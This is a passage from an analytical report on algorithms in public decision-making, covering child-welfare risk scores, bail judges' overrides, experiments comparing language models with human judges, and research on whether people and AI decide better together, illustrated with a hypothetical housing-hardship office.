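Child protection offers a more direct test of whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for its child-welfare hotline workers, who decide whether a report of neglect or abuse leads to an investigation. The screen labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close them. A software fault then set some inputs to zero, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and examined how workers had handled 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

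The workers caught many of the errors. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The results suggest that they were right to do so, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and for 15% of the others. This check covers only families that the workers chose to investigate, so the selective labels problem remains for those they did not.

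Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. This may be partly because the need for a supervisor's approval made it harder to close a case than to open one. Families who get needless visits might object to this imbalance, but an agency that worries more about missing a case of abuse than about making a needless visit might accept it.

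The study compares the displayed score with the score that the same algorithm should have shown. It therefore shows that people can correct for faulty data, which is a different skill from predicting better than an algorithm that works properly. De-Arteaga and her co-authors distinguish diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, from forecasting, where some mistakes are unavoidable. A hotline worker who sees a low score but finds an earlier report of neglect in the file has found a fact. A bail judge who has the same record as the algorithm and feels that the defendant is dangerous is making a rival forecast. This may explain part of the difference between the hotline workers and most of the bail judges.

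De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two conditions helped the workers. They could still open the underlying records, which held the correct information even when the score did not reflect it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is unknown whether people hired after 2016 would do as well, and this matters greatly to any office that expects its staff to catch errors for decades.

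### Trials that measure what happened to the children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm when they allocated investigations. They avoided the problem of missing outcomes by comparing children's later hospital records, which include injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family. In a sample of 4,681, access to the algorithm cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%, with larger benefits for disadvantaged groups. Such admissions are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Access also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Grimon and Mills report that workers became better at examining the complementary information that the algorithm emphasised.

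*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial that also found benefits, covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score beside the usual records arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of benefit than fewer injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the earlier reports.

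Both trials show that officials who keep their discretion can make good use of a score. Neither trial tested decisions based on the score alone, so they can't show whether the officials' overrides improved the results. Following the algorithm every time might have led to even better results or to much worse ones.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in which an algorithm did replace officials' decisions, though of a different kind. At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, managers normally choose which analyst handles which case. The researchers randomly gave some analysts a list of cases from their managers and others a list from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, while suggested completion dates, which were randomly assigned separately, raised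 it by about 4 points. Every case has a completion date whoever assigned it, so no outcomes are missing. Managers had been using their discretion to match cases to analysts, and the algorithm apparently could not copy this. A manager who works with the same few analysts every day probably learns things about them that aren't in any database, and she sees quickly whether she was right, whereas bail judges rarely get such clear feedback.

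### Following advice for protection

An official may also follow a recommendation that she thinks is wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses a change in Kentucky's bail rules to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Before June 2011, judges could see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From that month, a new policy also recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, while the algorithm calculated risk as before.

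Albright compares the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones, who got no new recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%. Some of this increase could have come from judges who began looking at the risk ratings only because the policy required it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. It also increased lenient bail by about 15 percentage points in minor cases where the defendant had no risk factors, although judges could have seen without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk.

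Albright's explanation is that if somebody a judge releases commits a crime, the judge bears the blame alone if she acted on her own initiative, but shares it with the people who designed the recommendation if she followed one. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have read the policy as a statement of what the state wanted from them.

This affects how to read every study of overrides. A judge may follow the advice because she agrees with it or only to protect herself, and she takes a personal risk by departing from it that has nothing to do with the defendant. An agency can reduce the problem by showing a prediction without recommending what to do, but it then loses a way to make lenient decisions safer for the officials who make them. That protection was probably a good part of the policy's effect in Kentucky.

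### What broken-leg cases look like in a bail court

Magistrates' rulings in Harris County show what sort of facts an algorithm misses. Manchanda and colleagues set aside about 18% of all cases because no good decision tree could predict the rulings, and they read the hearing forms for 100 of these. One defendant had missed an earlier court date because he was in custody somewhere else. The court data showed only the missed date, but the magistrate knew the reason and released him, which is close to a perfect broken-leg case. Two other men faced the same charge of family assault and looked alike in the data, but one attack was much more violent, and only the man who committed the less violent one got a personal bond.

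Some of the supposed exceptions were clerical errors, such as a form on which somebody had ticked the boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond. The 18% therefore does not measure how often magistrates know something decisive. It is also hard to tell whether a detail on a form changed the ruling. The researchers found an explanation in every form they sampled, but a fair test would include forms from cases the trees predicted correctly, which may contain details just as striking.

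Setting these cases aside also makes the trees look better, because the researchers removed rulings that good trees got wrong. The best tree for each magistrate matched between about 60% and 99% of rulings with all cases included, and 75% to 100% once these were removed. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a tree could match most rulings overall by always predicting refusal. The researchers also calculated a balanced accuracy, the average of the match rates for refusals and grants, which eases this concern. A tree that always predicted refusal would score only 50% on this measure, while the tree for one magistrate scored about 93%.

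The same 82.5% raises a doubt about the finding that two magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55% of the time, while a single magistrate agreed with herself 76% of the time. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of requests at random would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71). Agreement below that level suggests that some magistrates refuse far more often than others, or that the sampling gave extra weight to those who refuse less. Both may be true, because the study counts every pair of magistrates equally, however many cases they handled. The county still has a consistency problem, but part of it is probably that some magistrates are stricter than others in general. That is bias in individual magistrates, which is easier to correct than erratic rulings.

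The magistrate who released the man with the missed court date had a good reason, but without data on what defendants did later, nobody can tell whether magistrates' reasons are generally good. In the city Angelova and her co-authors studied, the weaker judges also acted on facts outside the algorithm's data, and doing so made their decisions worse.

### Can an office tell beforehand whose overrides to trust?

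The case for discretion is strongest where an official can check a fact that the algorithm lacks or has recorded wrongly, as the hotline workers did. It is weak where the official has the same record as the algorithm and only disagrees with its prediction. In the one study that directly measures bail judges' overrides, most judges would have done better by following the algorithm's advice. An institution would therefore want to give the power to override only to people who use it well.

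Personal characteristics do little to identify the better judges. In that study, they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement but otherwise resembled their colleagues, and one difference in one city is a poor basis for deciding who may sit in a bail court. The number of overrides does not identify them either. Hiring managers who made more overrides did worse, but good and bad judges overrode at similar rates.

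Past results are a better guide, but they take a long time to collect. Angelova and colleagues' figures imply an average misconduct rate of about 16%. Even if a judge's skill never changes, her measured rate will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.16 × 0.84 / n)

where n is the number of defendants she has released. With 200 defendants, this is 2.6 percentage points, more than the whole average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. It takes about 1,300 defendants to bring it down to one point. A busy city court may reach that number, but an officer who handles a few dozen hardship requests a year never will. An office that promoted whoever had the best record after a year would mostly be rewarding luck.

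An institution could instead try to identify the cases in which to trust the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for Dane County, with new crime as the outcome, and concluded that the judge should see the defendant's risk scores only when they were relatively high and came with a flag for risk of violence. The gain was tiny, a reduction of about 0.01 in the error rate.

A small office might learn more by judging the reasons for overrides instead of the officers who make them. If officers write down the fact behind each override, such as a care bill or a mistake in the wage data, the office can pool overrides that cite the same kind of fact across officers. Fifty overrides for care costs from ten officers are better evidence than five from one officer. If that kind of fact matters, the office can tell every officer to look for it, or add it to the rule. Officers will sometimes write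 down a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, so the office would still have to check the stated facts against the file. It should also assign files to officers at random, which takes almost no effort, because otherwise an officer who gets the hardest files will look like a poor judge.

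## Can a language model weigh a case as a person would?

Adding a recurring fact to the rule helps households that resemble earlier ones, but the next household's case may include a fact that no officer has written down. If a language model can weigh such a fact well, the office can automate its hardship clause without first turning the clause into a rule or a score.

Much of the evidence on whether models can do this comes from experiments that give them cases which researchers had already given to judges.

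### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier put the same appeal to 31 American federal judges. The file came in four versions. It portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same question, or went against it. Because the versions are otherwise alike, a simple subtraction measures how much sympathy matters:

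effect of sympathy = share of rulings for a sympathetic defendant − share of rulings for an unsympathetic one

GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges' rulings showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a post that another language model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. They call the model a formalist judge, meaning one that decides by the stated legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or fairness in the case.

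The evidence about judges is limited because there were only 31 of them, and the effect of sympathy comes from comparing about 15 with about 16 others. The precedent was also weak, according to a summary that Bownds (2017) quotes in *Decision-making*. A judge can reasonably give a weak precedent little weight, so following it did not necessarily make the model's decisions legally better.

### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

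A second experiment comes closer to the choice between an income limit and a hardship clause. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car-accident case. The people involved shared a home state, Kansas or Nebraska, and the accident happened in the other. Each judge had to choose which state's law applied, which could determine whether a cap limited the damages.

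In half of the experiment, the judge sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other half, the judge sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The standard does not name a state, but it usually produces a definite answer. Reppy lists cases in which courts applied the law of the parties' shared home state instead of the law of the place of injury. In a South Dakota case with an opinion by Circuit Judge Zinter (1992), the trial court had applied South Dakota law to a dispute between South Dakotans over an accident on a bus in Missouri. The expected answer in the experiment was therefore the law of the place of the accident under the rule and the law of the shared home state under the standard.

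The judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under the rule and less than 50% of the time under the standard. A coin toss between two states would give 50%. With about 30 judges in each group, chance alone moves such a figure by about nine percentage points, so the judges under the standard may not really have done worse than a coin toss. But they weren't choosing at random. In a summary for the *Conflict of Laws* blog, posted by Lutzi (2023) under the paper's title, Klerman and Spamann explain that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule. In their 2021 draft, they also report that, contrary to their expectations, many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

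Sympathy for one side had no detectable effect in this study, which weakens the view that it sways judges' decisions. That view rests mainly on the smaller war-crimes study. In the published abstract, Klerman and Spamann describe as weak at best both the evidence that law matters at all and the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do. The draft had called the evidence on rules and standards "stronger" than the evidence that law matters.

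Posner and Saran gave the accident case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Posner described the result in an April 2026 lecture and added that some of the human judges had made plain factual or legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's summary, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

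A perfect score means different things in the two states. A judge who picks the wrong state in Wyoming has broken the rule, but a judge who departs from the usual result in South Dakota may be using the discretion that the standard gives her. Posner and Saran acknowledge this, though they still count her ruling as an error. The models' score in South Dakota shows that they always reached the usual result, which is not quite the same as applying the standard well. The problem may also have been in their training data, because Klerman and Spamann's draft had been public since 2021.

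A perfect score on one problem does not mean a model will do as well on others. Gemini 3 Pro scores 87.03% on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, which ranks models on a broad set of legal tasks. The leader in autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 88.56%.

### Told to follow the law, or told to do justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the tension between rules and fairness. They used vignettes (short written cases) in six experiments to compare GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

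In Katz and Zamir's study, people balanced law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. Models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do had failed for Posner and Saran. Both prompts helped somewhat here, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

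The word "formalism" describes only half of this result, because the model also drops the law as soon as the instruction mentions justice. It seems to follow whichever aim the instruction names and leave out the other. This may be because AI companies train their models to follow instructions, although the experiments were not designed to find the cause. A housing office employee who writes "apply the regulations strictly" in the prompt instead of "reach a fair result" could therefore change thousands of decisions.

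The hardship clause also differs from most of these cases because it tells the officer to consider hardship, so she is following the law when she pays the mother because of her night-care bill. In the war-crimes appeal, sympathy was legally irrelevant, and a judge who acted on it departed from the law. A model that ignores a defendant's good character might therefore still give a care bill its proper weight. South Dakota's standard is a closer comparison, but it depends on where people live and where they crashed, and judging how badly a family needs money is a different task.

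The three models in Katz and Zamir's experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Stronger models are not necessarily more flexible. In *Silicon Formalism*, some of the other language models departed from the expected answer, as the judges did, and Posner and Saran conclude that models are moving towards stricter formalism. However, a single case about a car accident is limited evidence for such a trend. An office that wants to know how a current model balances rules and fairness should test that model on the office's own files.

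### Are the judges making mistakes?

The Washington Post interpreted the war-crimes result as a sign of either human judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and wondered whether these might be the same thing. The law school reproduces the extract in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

The accident case supports the first view well. Wyoming's rule leaves the judge no discretion, yet almost a quarter of the judges did not follow it. If a legislature has capped damages and a judge avoids the cap by choosing another state's law, she has replaced an elected body's decision with her own. A plaintiff with the same injury whose judge applies the cap gets less money. Some of the judges also simply got the facts wrong.

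Posner and Saran favour the second view because experienced judges depart from the rule more than students do. If experience makes people better at judging, knowing when to depart is probably part of the skill. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. He was assuming that experience improves this particular skill, but judges may also have become less careful with rules they seldom apply, and a student who has just taken a course on choice of law might well know the answer better. The setting may also matter, because the judges in these experiments faced no appeal or public criticism, both of which push real rulings towards the law.

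One way to tell the two views apart is to check whether different judges depart in the same cases. If departures express a shared sense of fairness, judges should make them for the same kinds of defendant, whereas mistakes should be scattered or follow some habit unrelated to fairness. The evidence from the accident case is mixed. The preference for full compensation could reflect a shared view that injured people deserve it, but falling back on the old place-of-accident rule looks more like habit.

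Posner has an explanation for the models' behaviour that doesn't depend on who is right. Models learn law largely from judicial opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story", the formal reasons a judge gives in public, and these may not be the reasons that moved her. Suppose an officer pays the mother out of pity, but writes in the file that care costs reduce the income available for rent. A model trained on such files would learn about care costs but not about the pity behind the decisions.

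This may not be a loss, because care costs are a reason the office can defend and apply to the next family, while pity depends on who writes the more moving letter. But if officers also refuse some families for reasons they never write down, the files will give a model a false picture of how the office decides. Posner's explanation is plausible but untested. Models also train on journalism, memoirs and legal scholarship, which discuss judges' real motives at length. Katz and Zamir's models became a little less rigid when asked to predict judges' decisions instead of acting as a judge, so they probably contain some of this knowledge.

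Posner also argues that a model can write a convincing opinion, but its stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. So if an office asks the model to justify a refusal, the office can check the justification against the file and the law, but can't rely on it to show which facts led to the refusal.

### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges have begun to use models for the narrower purpose of finding the ordinary meaning of words. In 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that judges might consult language models in this way, after considering whether the word "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. Supporters argue that a model trained on billions of words of everyday writing is a better guide than a judge's intuition or a dictionary, where a judge can pick the definition she likes.

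Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject this even assuming that a model can predict people's answers accurately. Their first objection is that somebody has to choose the question and the context. In a later case, Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", because a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. The models' definitions consistently required tangible force. A judge could instead have described the robbery and asked whether the cashier was physically restrained, and the English language doesn't settle which question is right.

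The choice of what counts as context can decide a case. When the US Supreme Court ruled on whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of … sex" protected gay and transgender employees, judges who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning reached opposite results. They disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 were part of the context. Pruss and Allen argue that no data can settle such a disagreement, because it is about what ought to count.

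Rulings might become more consistent if every judge used the same model and prompt, but the value choices would then move to the people who built the model and wrote the prompt, where a litigant would find them harder to see and challenge. For example, when Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams revisited Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, they tried several prompts and settled on one that came close to the results of a survey of people. This shows that a model can reproduce an answer researchers already have. But a court would want to use a model for questions that no survey has covered, and there it could not tell a good prompt from a bad one.

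Pruss and Allen's last objection would apply even to a perfect survey. A poll adds up people's opinions, including their prejudices, and Pruss and Allen argue that a court which adopts the total has given up its own job of deciding what the law is. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that supporters have not explained what makes a computer's output a legitimate interpretation. The objection also applies to standards such as reasonableness. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether models can predict how ordinary people judge what is reasonable. Even if they can, a court must still decide whether to follow what people would probably think.

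These arguments are strongest when a judge presents the model's answer as neutral evidence. They are weaker when the town council publishes guidance on hardship and the office uses a model to apply it, because the council has then made the main value choices in public. But they become strong again on any question the guidance does not cover.

### Consistency, correctness and sensitivity

Reports that a model "beats judges" often fail to distinguish three properties. A decision-maker is consistent if it gives the same answer in like cases. It is correct under the rule if it gives the answer the rule requires. It is sensitive to the case if its answer changes when a fact that ought to matter changes, but not when an irrelevant fact does. A program that applies only an income limit is always consistent and correct under that limit, but it is not sensitive to hardship.

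Models show consistency more clearly than any other property, and Katz and Zamir found far less noise in models' answers than in people's. But consistency is easily mistaken for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, and suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately. Suppose three judges give 12, 24 and 36 months for the same crime. Their sentences differ from the average of 24 by a mean of eight months, while a program that answers 24 matches it exactly. If the right sentence is 36 months, the program is wrong by a year and one of the judges is right.

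A model's consistency also has limits. Pruss and Allen point out that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the answer. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes experiments by a student named Chen, who found models less stable as "ordinary readers" than many people assume. Different models can also disagree with each other. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether a party should break a contract when paying compensation would be cheaper than performing it. On identical cases, one model recommended a breach 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Telling a model to act as an attorney made breach recommendations more common in some model families and less common in others. Two towns that bought different models could each decide very consistently and still treat the same family differently.

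A model that isn't moved by sympathy can still be swayed by other irrelevant facts. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models answered more consistently than people and voted to convict less often, in 21% of cases compared with 49%. Yet they shared the human participants' bias against White defendants. They also rated guilt as more likely when the alleged victim had reported the crime sooner, which hardly affected people's judgements.

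The housing office could test for sensitivity with the subtraction from the war-crimes experiment. It would take 100 files from households just above the limit and write three versions of each: one with a high care bill, one with the same bill in a letter full of spelling mistakes, and one with no care bill. With invented results, the numbers of households paid might look like this:

| Who decides | Care bill | Care bill, bad spelling | No care bill |
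|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit in code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Officers | 80 | 76 | 15 |
| Language model | 98 | 70 | 3 |

The care bill raises the officers' payment rate by 65 percentage points and the model's by 95, so the model looks better at recognising hardship. But bad spelling lowers the officers' rate by 4 points and the model's by 28. A test that used only well-spelled letters would have missed this, and the families harmed may be among those who most need the allowance. The office can run such a test without waiting to see who falls into arrears, so it can check a new kind of hardship before the first real case arrives. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which facts should change the answer.

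## Do people and AI decide better together?

In the invented test of 100 files, the officers and the model each made mistakes that the other would have avoided, so the office might do better by using both. Whether it does depends on what happens when they disagree.

Researchers compare teams of people and AI against two baselines. A team shows augmentation if it decides better than people alone, and synergy if it decides better than both people alone and AI alone. Suppose that officers decide 78% of files correctly, the model 85%, and officers who see the model's advice 82%. The advice helps the officers, so there is augmentation, but there is no synergy because the model alone would make fewer mistakes. Where the law requires a person to decide, augmentation may be all the office can aim for. An office that is free to use the model alone would pay more for a team like this one and get less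 accurate decisions.

### What 420 papers add up to

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI (g = 0.64 and −0.23).

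Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, so that researchers can pool results measured in minutes, marks or percentages:

g = J × (team's mean − comparison's mean) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate the effect. Suppose that officers alone get an average of 70 test files out of 100 right, with a standard deviation of 8. A g of 0.53 then means about four more correct files than officers alone, and a g of −0.35 means about three fewer than officers alone or AI alone, whichever does better. The measure does not show whether four files matter, and it treats a gain in speed like a gain in accuracy.

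Results also differ widely between experiments. About 93% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so an office can't predict its own result from the average. AI helped people most where the AI alone was stronger than the people alone. Teams that divided the work, for example by giving people and AI different subtasks, did better on both comparisons. People gained more when the AI explained its answers, although the 2024 study had found no significant effect of explanations on synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory. The features overlap across experiments, and the analysis doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the patterns may be accidental.

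AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, screened and read them, and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full text. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size extracted from 30 papers, but if the extraction had such errors in a tenth of all papers, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 4% of the time.

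The augmentation estimate of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy estimate rests on only 54 experiments. It shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 when the researchers removed eight outliers, but stayed clearly negative. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that the average team falls short is fairly strong.

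### Why overall accuracy does not settle the matter

Understanding how a team does worse than its better member requires looking at individual disagreements. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns.

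Suppose an officer and a model each assess the same 1,000 files. Both are right in 680, only the model is right in 170, only the officer is right in 100, and both are wrong in 50. Alone, the officer gets 780 right and the model 850. The officer then sees the model's answers and makes the final decisions. She never changes an answer that the model shares, so her decisions can change only in the 270 files where they disagree. Suppose she accepts the model's answer in 80% of the files where only the model is right, and keeps her own in 50% of the files where only she is right.

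| Who was right at first | Whose answer she chose | Files | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | The model's | 136 | Right |
| Only the model | Her own | 34 | Wrong |
| Only the officer | Her own | 50 | Right |
| Only the officer | The model's | 50 | Wrong |

The team gets 680 + 136 + 50 = 866 files right, 16 more than the model alone. By overruling the model, the officer corrects 50 of its errors but replaces 34 of its correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose instead that, when they disagree, she accepts the model's correct answers 60% of the time and keeps her own correct answers 60% of the time. The team then gets 680 + 102 + 60 = 842 files right, because she corrects 60 errors but introduces 68. That is 8 fewer than the model alone, though still many more than the officer alone.

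Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the final decision never departs from an answer that both gave, a team achieves synergy exactly when two conditions hold. Decisions that follow the person against the AI must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that follow the AI against the person. Where the AI is the more accurate of the two, the office only has to check the person's overrides, because the other condition then follows. If a is the share of the model's correct answers that she accepts in a disagreement, and k is the share of her own correct answers that she keeps, she improves on the model when

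100 × k > 170 × (1 − a)

An officer who can't tell good advice from bad accepts both equally often, so k = 1 − a and the condition can never hold. An officer who accepts 60% of the good advice and rejects 60% of the bad can tell them apart to some extent, but she still doesn't meet the condition, because the model is right in most of their disagreements.

The two accuracy rates alone do not show whether her review helps. In another office, the officer might again get 780 files right and the model 850, but with mostly the same mistakes, perhaps because the model learned from officers' old files. Both are right in 770 files, only the model in 80, only the officer in 10, and neither in 140. If, as in the first example, she accepts the model's answer in 80% of the files where only the model is right and keeps her own in 50% of those where only she is right, the team gets 770 + 64 + 5 = 839 right.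 That is 11 fewer than the model alone, whereas the same review added 16 correct decisions in the first office.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions. Medical professionals gave a diagnosis or rating, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in most of the sets. The last two columns below come from the published counts and cover only cases where just one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first.

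| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Accepted AI's correct answer | Kept own correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
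| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Synergy appeared in the last three rows, where people alone were slightly better than the AI, but not in the four rows where the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so the team misses the broken-leg cases.

The counts support the pattern but not this explanation of it. In the four failures, people kept at least 85% of their own correct answers, so they were still resisting the AI. They mainly erred by rejecting its correct answers, which they accepted in at most 41% of disagreements. In the bleeding study, people overruled the AI rightly 410 times and wrongly 649 times. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, accounted for only 75 errors in that study.

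People may struggle to improve on an AI's decisions largely because a better AI leaves fewer real exceptions for them to catch, as in the earlier example of the hardship score. If only the model is right in 250 files and only the officer is right in 30, an officer who accepts the model's answer in 90% of the 250 gets 25 of them wrong. To outperform the model, she must then keep her own answer in more than 25 of the 30, or over 83%. Few people in these studies came close to achieving both rates.

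The gains are uncertain too. None of these comparisons measures how well the doctors would have done by looking twice without AI. In the colitis study, more than half of the improvement over people alone came from cases where the person changed their answer even though the AI had agreed with it. A second look could produce that improvement without AI. The impressive result for X-rays comes from 288 decisions by seven orthopaedists.

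In the wider literature, too, the benefit of combining people and AI depends on which is better at the task alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination outperformed people alone where people were stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). They give results for two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

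### Showing people the advice

In many offices the recommendation is already on the screen when the officer opens the file. This arrangement is cheap, but it is also the one most likely to produce automation bias. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability GPT-4o gave that each one was true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when that probability was 100% than when it was 50%. This saves effort when the AI's confidence is justified, but it also means that people check least carefully where an error would be most surprising.

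The same participants still relied too little on the AI. When it was fairly confident, they would have done better by copying its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, since participants weighed the AI's information about correctly. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. An officer could therefore make both mistakes, skimming a file because the model reports high confidence and then overruling it on a hunch. Telling her how accurate the model is would do little to correct her overconfidence in her own judgement.

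The office could ask her to record her own answer before she sees the model's. She would then have to read the file properly, but she may become attached to her answer, as the doctors apparently did. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same attachment in data from ten tasks. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 34% of the time.

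Experts may decide better with AI when they choose for themselves when to consult it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 expert quiz players in teams with AI agents for 24 matches. The teams beat both the experts alone and the AI alone, but the experts underused correct suggestions far more often when an AI suggestion agreed with their own wrong first answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary online participants and showed them the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, on questions where it was unsure. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They gained mainly by adopting the model's correct suggestions, and did not become significantly better at catching its errors.

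### Keeping the two answers apart

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI should each answer without seeing the other's answer. If the two agree, the office accepts their answer. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing any advice. The researchers tested this on ten existing datasets by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked unaided. The datasets contain over 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest.

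This procedure beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice. They rejected its errors 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

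At these rates, the 1,000 files in the example would yield 680 + 58 + 80 = 818 correct decisions with advice and 680 + 121 + 47 = 848 with a tie-breaker. The tie-breaker adds 30 correct decisions, but the total is still 2 below the model's 850. Berger and colleagues likewise found that independent answers narrowed the gap where advised people did worse than the AI alone.

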